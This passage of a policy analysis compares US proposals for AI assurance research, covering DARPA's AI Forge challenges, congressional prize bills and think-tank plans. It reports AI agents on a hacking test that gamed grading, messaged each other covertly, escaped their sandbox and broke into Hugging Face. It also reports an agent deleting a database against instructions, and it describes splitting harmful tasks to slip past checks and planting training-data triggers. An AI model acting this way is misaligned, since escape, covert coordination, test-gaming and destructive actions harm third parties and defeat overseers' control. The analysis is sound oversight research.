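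Philanthropies would pay for prizes. A 2010 law already lets the heads of federal agencies run prize competitions with private money, so CAISI would not need new powers. In the most ambitious competition, each team would get a small computing cluster and enter mock agreements with the others about how to use it. A team could win money by breaking an agreement undetected or by proving that another team had broken one. This is a better design than the 2025 pilot because it rewards both attack and defense. Fist and colleagues acknowledge that the contestants could not match the skill of a hostile state's intelligence service.

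Philanthropies could also set up the consortium without the government, but Fist and colleagues think federal involvement will probably be crucial. The government can persuade rival companies to cooperate, and it knows what an international agreement would need to verify. Fist and colleagues also think federal participation would build confidence in the technology, although they concede that foreign governments might trust the tools less if Washington helped make them.

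DARPA and NSF would run separate verification programs. DARPA would build complete prototypes, following the precedent of Project Vela, its effort to verify Soviet compliance with the 1963 nuclear test ban. NSF would fund the underlying science, possibly through X-Labs, an initiative for which it has set aside $1.5 billion over ten years. Fist and colleagues defend the overlap with the consortium by arguing that the problem is urgent enough to justify trying several approaches at once. They do not estimate what the consortium or the DARPA program would cost.

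In 2025 the institute published an argument that CAISI's role was too narrow and that DARPA was too far from the companies. In a 2026 paper, it proposed central roles for both in a research program. The two papers were written by different people on different subjects, so this is not quite a reversal, but it weakens the earlier claim that existing agencies could not do this kind of work.

### What became of the office

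The AI Security Office still appears in the 2026 report, as one of six suggestions for improving cybersecurity. The Institute for Progress writes that the two departments "could" create the office and begin with a pilot, but gives no budget or timetable.

Other recommendations in the report would give parts of the office's job to other government bodies. Commerce would become the government's lead department on frontier AI, with CAISI as its center of expertise, which is hard to reconcile with a Defense-led office. The institute repeats its earlier budget request for CAISI. It also wants the center to place staff inside AI companies and sign contracts with them, for example to subsidize computing for their alignment teams. The Defense Department, intelligence agencies and CAISI would together build a prototype of a highly secure computing cluster. Fist and colleagues cite a RAND estimate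 of $37 million to $50 million for one proof-of-concept facility, about the same as the total the 2025 pilot would have split among three awards.

As of December 2026, the two departments do not appear to have created the office. In January 2026 the Institute for Progress listed proposals from the 2025 collection that had made progress. The X-Labs proposal had inspired the NSF program and a bipartisan bill, and a plan to rewrite insecure software had won its author grants to explore founding a nonprofit. The list did not include the AI Security Office. The institute also said it was broadening its focus to projects that could go ahead with philanthropic money alone, which does not help a plan that depends on two cabinet departments. When the government started AI Forge five months later, it worked through DARPA and NSF.

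## AI Forge: the program the government started at DARPA

While these proposals circulated, the government started a program at DARPA, an existing agency. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told officials to "launch a technology development program led by DARPA", working with CAISI and NSF, on interpretability, AI control and adversarial robustness. The instruction was one sentence long and included no budget or deadline. The plan appeared six weeks after the Federation of American Scientists published its memos and shortly before Miyazono proposed the AI Security Office. DARPA's *AI Forge*, which sets out the program's research problems, quotes the sentence as the origin of its three research areas.

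The plan was presidential policy, so Congress did not have to pass anything. DARPA and NSF could start with their existing powers and budgets.

### From an instruction to a program

In January 2026 DARPA held a workshop with eight leading AI companies, whose names it did not publish, and the chief AI officers of more than fifteen military and intelligence agencies. The participants agreed on a list of research problems. DARPA also consulted the people who wrote the Action Plan. Its account of the workshop does not mention universities, although they would do the research, so the problems seem to have come mainly from the companies that build the models and the agencies that want to use them. Turek said DARPA usually works this way, whereas researchers applying for an ordinary NSF grant propose the problems themselves.

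DARPA launched AI Forge on June 1, 2026, by publishing 15 challenges, five in each area, and asking universities what they could contribute. In the launch announcement, *AI Forge* (2026), DARPA promised to revisit the list every six months because the technology changes so fast. NSF published nearly the same text on its site but did not say how much money it would provide.

Universities had three weeks to answer the formal request, DARPA's *AI Forge Program* (2026). Each could send one response of up to eight pages, approved by a senior official such as the provost, and DARPA would not read submissions from individual professors. At the University of Colorado Boulder, an office collected details of people, equipment and past work for a coordinated reply (*NSF-DARPA Request for Information*). DARPA also asked whether a university had ever signed a subcontract with government terms within 30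 days of selection and, if not, which rules slowed it down. The question is sensible because the list of problems may change before a slow negotiation ends.

Nearly 130 responses arrived. DARPA wrote that they confirmed an "urgent, nationwide demand" for the program. That reading is generous, because respondents had to write only eight pages for a chance at federal money, in a year when the president had asked Congress to cut NSF's budget by more than half. The responses do show that the program will not lack applicants.

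### Three of the fifteen challenges

The first interpretability challenge is to find the causes of a model's decisions. Many current methods show only that some internal pattern was active when the model made a decision. Suppose a model that reviews satellite images mistakes a truck for a missile launcher, and researchers notice that a pattern associated with snow was active. They can suppress the pattern and run the model again to test whether it contributed to the mistake. If the mistake disappears, the pattern helped cause it, and an operator can expect more such mistakes in winter.

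Researchers can already run tests like this in small demonstrations. DARPA wants methods that work on systems in use and let operators predict how a model will behave under stress. This goal partly solves the problem of scoring interpretability research. Testers can give one group of operators an explanation of the model, give another group none, and compare how well the two groups predict its failures, so a team could not score well with explanations that merely sound convincing.

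DARPA defines AI control broadly, as techniques for building systems that "reliably execute human intent". This includes training a model to stop and ask for help when it is unsure, as well as containing a model that does not share its operator's aims. In the sandboxing challenge, which is about containment, researchers would assume that an AI agent cannot be trusted and then build an environment that limits what it can do, which tools it can use and where information can flow. For instance, an agent that handles both secret and public documents must not copy from one to the other.

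The difficulty is that safety checks slow agents down. If an agent takes 10,000 actions and each check takes two seconds, checking every action in advance would add more than five hours. DARPA suggests approving only high-stakes actions in advance, monitoring others afterward and auditing a sample. If one action in a hundred needed approval, the delay would fall to about three minutes. But somebody has to decide beforehand which actions are dangerous, and an agent could divide a harmful task into steps that each look harmless. The attack on Hugging Face, a month after the launch, showed that developers badly need better sandboxes.

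The robustness challenge on training data concerns the sleeper agents that Miyazono wanted a new office to tackle. DARPA judges that nobody can guarantee the integrity of data gathered from the whole internet. It adds that an attacker may need to alter only a small number of files to plant a hidden trigger, however large the dataset. It proposes accepting that some bad data will get in and limiting the harm.

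One known method divides the data into, say, nine parts, trains a separate model on each, and lets the models vote. An attacker whose files reached only two of the parts could sway at most two of the nine votes. Developers of frontier models are unlikely to adopt this version because each model would learn from only a ninth of the data and so be weaker. The research problem is to get a similar guarantee with trade-offs developers will accept. DARPA also wants tests that reveal a trigger's effects even when nobody can find the files that caused it, which is close to what TrojAI attempted.

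None of the 15 challenges has a numerical target. DARPA poses each as a question and describes the kind of result it wants. Individual awards may set firmer goals, but outsiders cannot judge from the public list whether a challenge has been met.

### Project Ventures

AI Forge funds research through awards called Project Ventures, each led by a university and lasting up to a year. In its June request, DARPA gave a range of $750,000 to "$3M or higher" and expected to make several awards a year. But the first round capped awards at $1.5 million, including overhead, according to *About AI Forge*, a page by GovSignals, the company that runs the program's website. If overhead takes about a third, an award at the cap would pay for roughly ten researchers for a year. The cap excludes cloud computing, for which teams submit a separate estimate.

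The awards come through a forum of universities, companies and government agencies, somewhat like the consortium Kraprayoon proposed a year earlier. Riverside Research, a nonprofit, administers the forum. A university submits a five-page abstract on one challenge. The forum's Governing Council invites some teams to a Pitch Day and picks the winners, and Riverside negotiates a subcontract with each. After 12 months, the winning teams demonstrate their results to the council. GovSignals expects a new call for proposals about every six months.

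Each university may lead only one submission per round, whatever the size of its AI department, but its researchers can still join teams led by other universities. The lead researcher must spend at least a fifth of their working time on the project, which should discourage famous professors from lending their names without doing the work.

DARPA told universities not to respond to its June request if they would not share their intellectual property with the forum. It has since encouraged universities to release their results under Apache 2.0, a license that lets anyone use and modify the work. Open release fits the economic case for public funding, but it also lets foreign developers use the results, which is a drawback for a program meant to strengthen American security.

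It is less clear how much access the teams will get to the companies' models. DARPA promises "frontier-scale compute and models", and applicants in the first round could ask for cloud computing or model credits. Credits normally buy only an ordinary customer's access. That would be enough for another interpretability challenge, on tracing failures that develop over many steps, because DARPA designed it for researchers who cannot see inside the model. Teams studying the causes of a model's decisions would have to use open-weight models unless a company gave them more access.

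### What DARPA had announced by December 2026

By late August, GovSignals listed 129 participating institutions, from MIT, Harvard and Berkeley to Central Connecticut State University. The number reflects interest more than activity, since the same page showed no active Project Ventures and no published results. The first round had already closed, according to GovSignals' *AI Forge*. The program reached this stage thirteen months after the Action Plan, even though DARPA needed no new law and already had the staff.

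As of early December, DARPA does not appear to have announced a winner, a total budget, or a public date for a Pitch Day. The lack of a public date means little, because applicants receive the date privately. The site was also somewhat out of date, and in late November it still carried a notice that the next schedule would appear on October 23.

Without a total, the program's size can only be estimated. Six awards a year at the first round's cap would cost $9 million. Ten awards of $3 million each would cost $30 million, or 0.7 percent of DARPA's 2026 budget. Computing and administration would add to both figures, and computing could add a lot. On these assumptions, the research awards alone would cost at most about half of the $61 million that Kraprayoon's plan would raise from DARPA and NSF at the low end, and about an eighth of the cost of Miyazono's pilot.

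By late November, the site had a second list of challenges. GovSignals shows nine challenges in four areas, compared with 15 in three areas on the first list. The new area is AI assurance, in the program's narrow sense of the term.

| Area | Challenges in June | Challenges in November |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 5 | 2 |
| AI control | 5 | 3 |
| Adversarial robustness | 5 | 2 |
| AI assurance | none | 2 |

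The fourth area looks mostly like a reorganization. One assurance challenge, checking scientific results that exceed human expertise, was listed under interpretability in June, where it did not fit well. The other, maintaining trust in a system over time, continues a June challenge on tests that predict how an agent will perform in real use. In a larger change, controlling AI systems that do research on their own now has its own heading, whereas in June it was only one use for a sandbox. This brings AI Forge closer to the automated AI research that worried Fist and colleagues.

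Other subjects no longer appear in any title on the second list, including poisoned training data, groups of agents, and systems that keep learning after release. Some of this work may fit under broader titles, such as the one on keeping AI secure "through compromise and disruption". But a university can resubmit a rejected idea only if it matches the current list, and a team that planned its research around one of the old challenges may have to revise its plan.

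### DARPA's reasons and the program's limits

DARPA chose a national security focus, arguing that military users need things that companies have little commercial reason to develop. An AI system in combat may have to act faster than a person can supervise it, work with old equipment and meet strict certification rules. AI Forge is supposed to do the risky early research, after which companies might invest in it themselves.

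The argument is strong for some of the challenges and weak for others. Few commercial customers need an agent that can move between levels of classification without leaking secrets. But every company that sells AI agents has a reason to build a better sandbox, and a company whose agents obey an attacker will lose customers. Public money may still help with these problems because companies have not solved them, but it is harder to argue that companies are ignoring them.

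The military focus also affects which questions researchers may ask. One June challenge concerned continual learning, in which a system keeps learning from new data while in use. An enemy could gradually corrupt such a system by feeding it false data. DARPA took "the position that the operational benefits of continual learning outweigh the risks" and asked for ways to make it safer. A civilian agency might first have asked whether anyone should use such systems in high-stakes settings. Of the 13 government sponsors GovSignals lists, 11 are military or intelligence bodies, and the other two are NSF and CAISI. Some researchers also object to taking any military money.

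The results can also be used outside the military, however. Applicants must propose fundamental research, the government's category for work that scientists can normally publish. A hospital could use a method for tracing an agent's mistakes as easily as an air base could. AI Forge is therefore more open than many defense programs, and its national security focus restricts which problems researchers study more than who can use the results.

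Universities lead the projects because they and companies each lack something the other has. Matthew Marge, who manages the program at DARPA, said that companies have the models and computing power, while universities do basic research and train future talent. He argued that work that needs both is "difficult to pursue in either environment alone". DARPA also hopes people will move more freely between universities, companies and government.

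AI Forge's eligibility rules exclude or restrict some obvious candidates. National laboratories and other federally funded research centers cannot take part, even as subcontractors. An independent group such as Redwood Research, which helped found the field of AI control, could join only as a university's partner and with Riverside's approval. Project leaders and their deputies must be US citizens or permanent residents. A researcher on a work visa can serve as technical lead, but DARPA must approve foreign participants before the pitch phase. American AI departments depend heavily on foreign students and staff, so the paperwork may deter some good teams.

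Companies will influence the projects without leading them. DARPA tells them that by joining the forum they can "help shape the verification infrastructure for the next generation of AI systems", and it planned to let representatives of companies that had joined review the universities' responses. The companies' engineers know the technology best, and a method that the companies helped to specify is more likely to be adopted. But they would also be helping to define tests that their own products may later have to pass. GovSignals does not name the members of the Governing Council in its description of the selection process, so outsiders cannot tell how much influence the companies have in choosing projects.

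The one-year limit suits a field where models change every few months. A short project can test a risky idea cheaply, and DARPA can drop a subject at the next revision without canceling anything. In this respect, a Project Venture is more like one of DARPA's seedlings than a full program.

Weaknesses in assurance methods often take more than a year to appear. TrojAI's testers exposed the flaws in the best detectors only because they kept building new models. A Project Venture could end with an impressive demonstration, after which nobody would try the method again. Involving students is also difficult, because a doctorate takes about five years and a university cannot easily hire for a project that may not continue.

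DARPA could reduce the risk without making every project longer. It could reserve money to extend the best ones and have an independent tester run each method on models the project team has never seen. CAISI is the natural choice of tester because it already tests models and belongs to the forum, although its staff has little time to spare.

### DARPA's other assurance programs

AI Forge is one of several DARPA programs on assurance, and another, Artificial Intelligence Quantified (AIQ), already pays for independent testing. AIQ combines mathematics with experiments to establish when an AI system's performance can be guaranteed. Kitware's *Guaranteeing Foundation Models for High-Stakes Settings* (2025) reports that the software company won a $3.7 million contract to develop an evaluation framework for AIQ and run its tests. The contract is worth more than two Project Ventures funded at the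 first round's cap.

CLARA instead aims to build systems that are easier to check. Machine learning alone is hard to explain and verify, which has slowed its adoption for critical military uses, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DARPA researchers ask industry for high-assurance artificial intelligence (AI) and machine learning*. CLARA's teams therefore combine it with automated reasoning, in which software draws conclusions from explicit rules. For example, a learned component might identify a vehicle in an image, and a reasoning component might apply written rules to decide whether to report it. A person could check the second step line by line, though not the first. Like AI Forge's teams, CLARA's are expected to produce open-source software.

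SABER, the red-teaming program that the Federation's interpretability memo cited, looks for weaknesses in particular military systems, while AI Forge funds research that could apply to many. DARPA does not advertise a total budget for AIQ, CLARA or SABER.

This work is part of a much larger investment in AI. DARPA put more than $2 billion into the field through AI Next, a campaign it began in 2018, according to its *Reimagining the future of artificial intelligence for national security*. Most of that money went to making AI more useful to the military. A later initiative, AI Forward, focuses on making AI trustworthy. DARPA has long experience with assurance and several programs to build on, but it has not published how much it spends on assurance as a whole.

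## Americans for Responsible Innovation and the bills in Congress

AI Forge is based on a presidential plan and funded with money DARPA already had, so DARPA could close it without asking Congress. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) wants a firmer commitment from lawmakers. After OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, ARI policy analyst Aaron Dorshow called on Congress to require and fund programs for "AI assurance research and moonshots." Several bills already touch on this research, but most are mainly about testing and standards. The one bill devoted to the research would authorize $10 million over five years.

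### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI's hacking test had 898 tasks, and no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of them, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The company intended each AI agent to work alone and without internet access. Agents that got stuck left messages for one another in a shared software service and used flaws in that service to reach the internet. Over several days they broke into Hugging Face to look for answers. Agents running on an unreleased research model did most of it.

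Most of the agents already had correct answers, also obtained by cheating, but believed the grading software would check their method. It did not, so the attack could not have raised their scores. A few agents read the messages and refused to join in, writing in their reasoning that the attack was unethical. Booth (2026) wrote in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that Hugging Face reported the break-in to the police before it knew whose models were responsible.

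### Missing research or unused safeguards?

Dorshow treats the incident as evidence that assurance research is too far behind. He notes that OpenAI never programmed its models to break out, so there is no line of code to fix. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, similarly writes in *The Hugging Face hack was just a matter of time* (2026) that developers had long expected such an incident and that the best scientists still do not know how to prevent one.

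OpenAI's own account mostly supports a different explanation, that the company had useful safeguards but was not using them. OpenAI (2026) explained in its first statement that it had deliberately switched off the filters that stop customers from hacking with its models, because the test was meant to measure hacking ability. That choice is defensible, but OpenAI also had monitoring software that reads a model's written reasoning and alerts staff to anything dangerous. The company was not running such software on the test, although it could have done so without spoiling the test.

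OpenAI later calculated that its monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. It also found that giving a model the instructions and surrounding software used in ChatGPT could make it over 100 times less likely to attack computer systems during the test. In late May, one OpenAI team had seen an agent using the message board and reaching the internet, but the people who led the security response in early July did not understand what was happening.

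In *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, security engineer Marius Horatau (2026) calls the incident an operational failure. Every agent could reach a shared component with network access, and Horatau argues that modern sandboxes are supposed to be built on the assumption that something inside will eventually get out.

OpenAI's figures probably overstate somewhat how well its safeguards work. The company tested the monitors it was using in August, when it knew what to look for, and it has an interest in showing that its products are safer than its experiments. Even so, a warning a day early would have been valuable, and it required no scientific breakthrough.

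OpenAI found that agents had probed for hidden files and test code increasingly often during an earlier training run, and that training had rewarded them for it. It believes the unauthorized messages grew out of training that allowed agents to cooperate, but this is an inference from what the agents did and wrote. Interpretability research might eventually confirm it, or explain why some agents refused when others did not. The monitors depend on models continuing to write down their plans in a form that people and software can follow.

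The incident is therefore better evidence for making companies use their existing safeguards than for creating a new research program. A federal program that began in 2025 would probably not have prevented it, because OpenAI was not applying the methods already available. Toner proposes oversight as the remedy and suggests that companies regularly run their pre-release safety tests on the best models they use internally, perhaps every quarter. She also notes that no current policy would have required OpenAI to tell the government about the incident.

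Dorshow has a stronger argument about the government's own use of AI. Intelligence agencies are adopting AI systems in places where the public is unlikely to hear about failures. They can't rely on outsiders to discover problems, so they have more reason to want good evidence before they use a system.

### Two precedents and a missing plan

Dorshow argues that the federal government has paid for this kind of public good before. He cites the Human Genome Project and the research funding of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), two precedents that would suggest quite different programs.

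The genome project was a coordinated effort with a defined end. It ran from 1990 to 2003, cost about $2.7 billion in 1991 dollars, and set out to read the roughly three billion letters of human DNA, so anyone could see how much remained to be done. AI assurance has no such endpoint, which also weakens the Manhattan Project analogy. The genome project is a better model for shared resources. For example, the government could pay for a large public library of models with known hidden flaws that every research team could use to test its methods, much as biologists everywhere use the published genome.

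NIH, by contrast, mostly gives grants for projects that researchers propose, as NSF does. Neither precedent is an ARPA, and Dorshow does not choose between them.

His short appeal leaves most of the design to Congress. He also does not name an agency to run the programs, suggest a budget, or explain how anyone would select and judge the research. "Moonshots" could mean prizes, large contracts or a single national project. He says AI Forge shows that the administration understands the need, and he asks Congress to "build on that foundation", but he does not say whether he wants to enlarge AI Forge or add something beside it.

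ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* is much more detailed, but it is a plan for regulation. It uses "assurance" to mean government examiners checking that AI companies meet federal safety standards. If a spending bill used the word this way, money for assurance would pay for inspectors rather than research.

### A $10 million prize bill

Dorshow recommends only one piece of legislation, the *Reliable Artificial Intelligence Research Act of 2025*, which he calls a first step. Senators Maggie Hassan, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced it as S. 3336 on December 3, 2025. It would require the secretary of homeland security to start at least two prize competitions within 270 days after the bill becomes law.

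One competition would be for interpretability research relevant to AI products that are on sale or widely used. The other would be for capable AI models that resist attack well enough for at least one high-risk use in government or industry. The secretary would have to consult the Commerce Department, NIST, NSF and the national cyber director, but the bill does not mention DARPA. The department could hire another organization to design and run the competitions, and would report to Congress within 180 days after the first competition ended.

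The bill does not set the size of any prize. It authorizes $10 million in total for fiscal years 2026 through 2030, which would have to cover both competitions and the cost of running them. That is 4 percent of the pilot Miyazono proposed, and less than the cost of seven AI Forge projects at the first round's cap. The text also mistakenly authorizes the money to carry out "this section", which contains only the authorization.

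The Department of Homeland Security is an unusual agency for this research. It has a reason to want robust AI because it protects critical infrastructure from hackers, but it is not among the main funders of AI science. Hassan sits on the Senate's homeland security committee, which may explain the choice. The department could already run these contests under the 2010 prize law if it had the money, so the bill would mainly make them mandatory.

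AIP lists the bill's introduction as the only action on it, and PolicySoup, a bill tracker, shows it still in committee. The first of the five fiscal years the bill covers has already ended.

### How prizes compare with ARPA contracts

Unlike an ARPA contract, a prize pays for a result rather than for work toward one. The sponsor does not have to guess which team or method will succeed, and it owes nothing if everybody fails. People unknown to the program manager can also enter. The disadvantage is that contestants have to pay their own costs first.

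If Homeland Security offered $2 million in prize money and ten equally good teams each had to spend $500,000 to compete, each team's expected winnings would be $200,000. A team would therefore enter only if it also wanted the publicity or already planned to do the work. If all ten entered, the government would get $5 million of research for $2 million. If none did, it would keep its money but get no research. With the same $2 million, a DARPA manager could pay the full costs of four teams, move money away from any that fell behind, and keep what the teams had learned even if none fully succeeded.

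DARPA has used prizes successfully when anyone could see who had won. In 2004 it offered $1 million for a driverless vehicle that could cross a long desert course, and no entrant got farther than eight miles. It doubled the prize the next year, and five vehicles finished.

Robustness is the better subject for such a contest. The Hassan-Banks bill would allow a red-teaming phase, in which judges could count how often attackers managed to break each submitted model. Judges would also have to score usefulness, because a model that refuses every request is very hard to misuse. This is presumably why the bill asks for "capable" models. Training a capable model from scratch costs far more than the whole $10 million, so most contestants would have to modify open-weight models, and the prize money would be negligible to the large AI companies.

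Interpretability is less suited to a competition. The bill would have the secretary consider how broadly a submission's principles apply, its practical value, and how likely it is to create standards. A panel of experts could make those judgments, but two panels might well choose different winners. Contestants who can't tell what will win have less reason to risk their own money. A competition to find planted flaws would be easier to judge, although teams might tailor their tools to the contest, as they did in TrojAI.

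Prizes also don't help researchers get deeper access to closed models. A program manager can negotiate that access with an AI company and share it with several teams, but contestants under the bill would have to arrange their own. The 2010 prize law requires individual winners to be US citizens or permanent residents, which would exclude many of the graduate students who do this research.

The two methods can be combined. In the AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in 2025, DARPA offered nearly $30 million for software that finds and repairs security flaws. The total included $1 million for each of seven small companies to help them afford to compete. Several AI companies also provided access to their models. A similar contest for AI assurance could start with contracts, while researchers work out what to measure, and end with a prize once they have a reliable test.

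### Research in the other bills

Senator Brian Schatz, a Democrat, took a more direct approach in July 2025 with an amendment to the annual defense bill. It would have given DARPA's director 90 days to identify research that could make pre-deployment tests of AI models more reliable. It would also have required the director to start work on reliability, mechanistic interpretability and hardware security, but it provided no money. The amendment covered methods for examining a model's internals and for detecting hidden behavior that could undermine a military mission, according to the Congressional Record's *Artificial Intelligence Reliability Research for Defense*.

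The Senate ordered the amendment "to lie on the table", which meant it would have no effect unless the Senate took it up. The AI Action Plan gave DARPA a similar job the same month, so the administration did much of what Schatz wanted. His amendment would also have required a report to Congress within a year and required that unclassified findings be shared with other scientists. Such a report would be useful now because DARPA has published little about AI Forge's spending.

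The *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026*, S. 3952, has two Republican and two Democratic sponsors. Its assurance provisions mostly cover testing and voluntary standards, through a center at NIST and shared test facilities. The only substantial opportunity for assurance research is a program of "grand challenge" prizes, which the White House science office and an interagency committee "may" set up. The 14 suggested priorities for the prizes include interpretability, control and robustness, along with ship navigation and detecting fentanyl at the border, and officials could leave out assurance entirely.

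However, the prize program is better designed than the one in the Hassan-Banks bill. For each challenge, the science office would have to publish a specific problem, clear targets and a method of checking results, and DARPA's director would help choose the challenges. The bill would also require the Government Accountability Office to study whether past federal prizes were cost-effective and whether grants or contracts would have produced similar technology. Modern Action, another tracker, lists this bill as in committee too.

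Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, wrote the draft *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. It is mainly a regulatory bill, with disclosure rules and outside audits for the largest developers, and limits on state AI laws. It would make American leadership in interpretability and robustness research part of CAISI's purpose, but the duties it gives the center are mostly evaluations, guidelines and standards. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the draft would provide $300 million over three years for all of the center's work. The draft also has a section on grand challenges.

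Obernolte's narrower *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), H.R. 9363, originally gave CAISI only one research program, to measure what AI systems can and cannot do. The House Science Committee reports that its members added explainability and interpretability research by voice vote, then approved the bill 29–0. They set aside none of the bill's $20 million a year for this research, so it would have to compete for money with testing that the center already can't afford. Another House bill, the *American Leadership in AI Act*, has a section on AI prize competitions.

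| Measure | Assurance research | Money | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable AI Research Act | Two or more prize competitions at Homeland Security | $10 million over five years | In Senate committee |
| Schatz amendment | A DARPA research effort and a report | None stated | Ordered to lie on the table |
| Future of AI Innovation Act | Optional prizes | No sum for prizes | In Senate committee |
| Great American AI Act | Part of CAISI's general purpose | $300 million over three years for all of CAISI | Discussion draft, June 2026 |
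| AI Security and Innovation Act | Measurement and interpretability research at CAISI | $20 million a year for all of CAISI | Approved by House committee |

None of these measures would give program managers the power to choose, fund and stop competing projects. Schatz's amendment came closest, because DARPA's program managers already have that power.

### A similar request from the right

The America First Policy Institute, a think tank founded by former officials of the first Trump administration, wants much the same research as ARI but makes a more specific request. In *Accelerating AI Agent Adoption Through Improved Security*, Mahmood (2026) asks Congress for tens of millions of dollars a year for work on interpretability, control and robustness at DARPA and NSF. The two agencies would offer prizes as well as grants. The paper came out on May 19, two weeks before DARPA launched AI Forge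 and two months before the attack on Hugging Face became public.

Mahmood mainly wants companies, agencies and soldiers to use AI agents sooner. He argues that they hold back because agents are unpredictable and easy to hijack. In one of his examples, an agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database in July 2025 despite explicit instructions not to. In another, the director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence laboratory had to run to her computer to stop an agent from deleting her email. He compares reliability to a military chain of command, since the armed forces would not accept a recruit who might ignore orders.

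He makes the same economic argument as ARI, but adds that dedicated funding from Congress would protect multiyear research from changes of administration. AI Forge's one-year projects lack such funding. He also suggests that Congress could set minimum security standards for all AI developers and protect employees who report security problems. Many advocates of stricter AI regulation share these positions.

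Tens of millions of dollars a year would be modest for DARPA, but it could easily match or exceed what AI Forge's awards are likely to cost. It would also be several times the average of $2 million a year in the Hassan-Banks bill.

Lawmakers have found it easier to agree that the research matters than to agree on how much to spend on it. Party differences do not seem to be the main obstacle, since three of the bills have sponsors from both parties and every committee member who voted on H.R. 9363 supported it. Babin, the House Science Committee's Republican chairman, said at the same meeting that CAISI's funding should perhaps be even higher than the proposed amendments would allow, but Obernolte withdrew his $100 million amendment.

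Bills that have not passed when the current Congess ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to introduce them again. Mahmood's request could move faster. DARPA and NSF already have the authority to do the research, so Congress could add the money to their annual appropriations.

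## Where each body would sit, what it would cost and what it would do

None of the proposals described so far would create a free-standing civilian agency like DARPA. The AI Security Office comes closest because it would have its own director and outside contracts, but it would belong to two departments. Hammond proposed a joint venture with the AI companies. Other proposals would enlarge the Commerce Department's center or, as Mahmood (2026) suggests, give DARPA and NSF more money for the research.

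The table covers the policy organizations' proposals and AI Forge, but not the bills in Congress. "Not stated" means that the proposal does not include that information.

| Proposal | Host | New body or program line | First and later money | Staff | Research scope | Share contracted out | What Congress must do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foundation for American Innovation: Manhattan Project | Energy Department, or a civilian agency such as NIST | New joint venture with AI companies | No budget; "several billion dollars" for training runs | Not stated | Safety and alignment of the most powerful models | Not stated | Not stated |
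| Kraprayoon: research consortium | DARPA and NSF | Program lines and a consortium | Fellowship: $5–10 million pilot, then about $40 million a year. Rest: 5–10% of existing AI research funds | Not stated | Unexpected abilities, hardware security, AI agents | Not stated | Nothing to start; dedicated money for the full plan |
| Federation of American Scientists: interpretability memo | DARPA, NSF, CAISI and agencies that buy AI | Program lines and a purchasing preference | Not stated | Not stated | Interpretability | Not stated | Appropriate money |
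| Federation of American Scientists: CAISI+ | Commerce Department | Enlarged center | $155–275 million to set up, $67–155 million a year to run | 80–150 technical staff | Alignment, control and security, beside testing and emergency advice | Not stated | Five-year authorization, new money, adviser's role in law |
| Institute for Progress: AI Security Office | Defense and Commerce Departments | New office | $250 million pilot, then several billion dollars over several years | Under 200 | Sleeper agents, later all of AI development | About 80% | Nothing new for the pilot; money for the full program |
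| Fist and colleagues: verification research | CAISI with industry; DARPA; NSF | Consortium and program lines | Not stated | Not stated | Checking how others use AI computing power | Not stated | No extra money for NSF's part; otherwise not stated |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation: research and moonshots | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | AI assurance | Not stated | Require and fund programs |
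| Mahmood: reliability research | DARPA and NSF | Program lines | Tens of millions of dollars a year | Not stated | Interpretability, control and robustness | Not stated | Appropriate money |
| DARPA: AI Forge | DARPA, with NSF and CAISI | Program line | No total; awards of $750,000 to $3 million or more, capped at $1.5 million in the first round | Not stated | Interpretability, control, robustness and, since November, assurance | Not stated; universities lead the projects | Nothing new |

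Some of the plans in the table are compatible. The Federation of American Scientists published three of them, and the Institute for Progress published two. Mahmood's America First Policy Institute wants the research at DARPA and NSF, but according to Fist and colleagues, it has also recommended $50 million to $100 million a year to expand CAISI, the testing center.

### A laboratory, a regulator and a directive

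Three other proposals would place the work elsewhere or leave the government's structure as it is. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* proposes that the Commerce Department sponsor a federally funded research and development center, which the government pays for and an outside organization runs under a long-term contract. Most of the Energy Department's national laboratories work this way, and NIST has sponsored one for cybersecurity, run by the nonprofit MITRE, since 2014.

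The laboratory would study the science of AI, look for security risks, support American leadership in international standards and help with export controls. Commerce could probably establish it under existing purchasing rules, so Congress would mainly have to provide the money. The operator could pay researchers more than the civil service does, which would ease one of CAISI's main problems. But Commerce would be choosing one organization for years at a time, whereas an ARPA manager can hire several and drop the weakest. Current rules would also exclude the laboratory from AI Forge, according to GovSignals, which lists federally funded research centers among the ineligible bodies.

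ControlAI, a campaign group that wants to prevent the development of superintelligent AI, would turn the former US AI Safety Institute into an independent US AI Security Institute. Congress would give it permanent authority as both a security agency and a regulator. This is the only proposal that would give the Commerce center's work to an independent agency. The institute would not be an ARPA, because its main purpose would be to control the development of dangerous systems.

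The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (2025), a Washington think tank, wanted the government to direct its existing civilian and defense research agencies, rather than a new body, to prioritize AI security and reliability. The agencies would use their special contracting powers to bring in companies that do not usually work for the government. The White House would list critical AI security technologies in its annual research priorities and help funders write technology roadmaps. The institute also linked to Kraprayoon's memo on its site, so its support for that plan should not be counted as a separate proposal.

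After Anthropic's Mythos Preview showed advanced hacking abilities in 2026, a later memo from the institute urged more investment in AI safety research, along with outside testing and emergency planning, according to Digital Watch's *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy warns of frontier AI cybersecurity risks*. Most of the reported recommendations concern protection against theft and cyberattack, and they do not include a new research agency.

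| Proposal | Host | Form | Work | What Congress must do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federation of American Scientists: National AI Laboratory | Commerce Department | New center run by a contractor | Science of AI, standards, security risks, export controls | Provide money |
| ControlAI: US AI Security Institute | Independent | New agency built on an existing center | Security and regulation | Pass a permanent authorization |
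| Institute for AI Policy and Strategy: research priorities | Existing civilian and defense agencies | Program lines | Security and reliability of AI models | Nothing new to start |

### Sums that buy different things

The AI Security Office would spend $250 million on a six-month pilot, while CAISI+ would need funding every year. The same $250 million would run CAISI+ for between a year and a half and nearly four years, depending on which estimate of its annual cost is used, or pay for Kraprayoon's fellowship for about six years.

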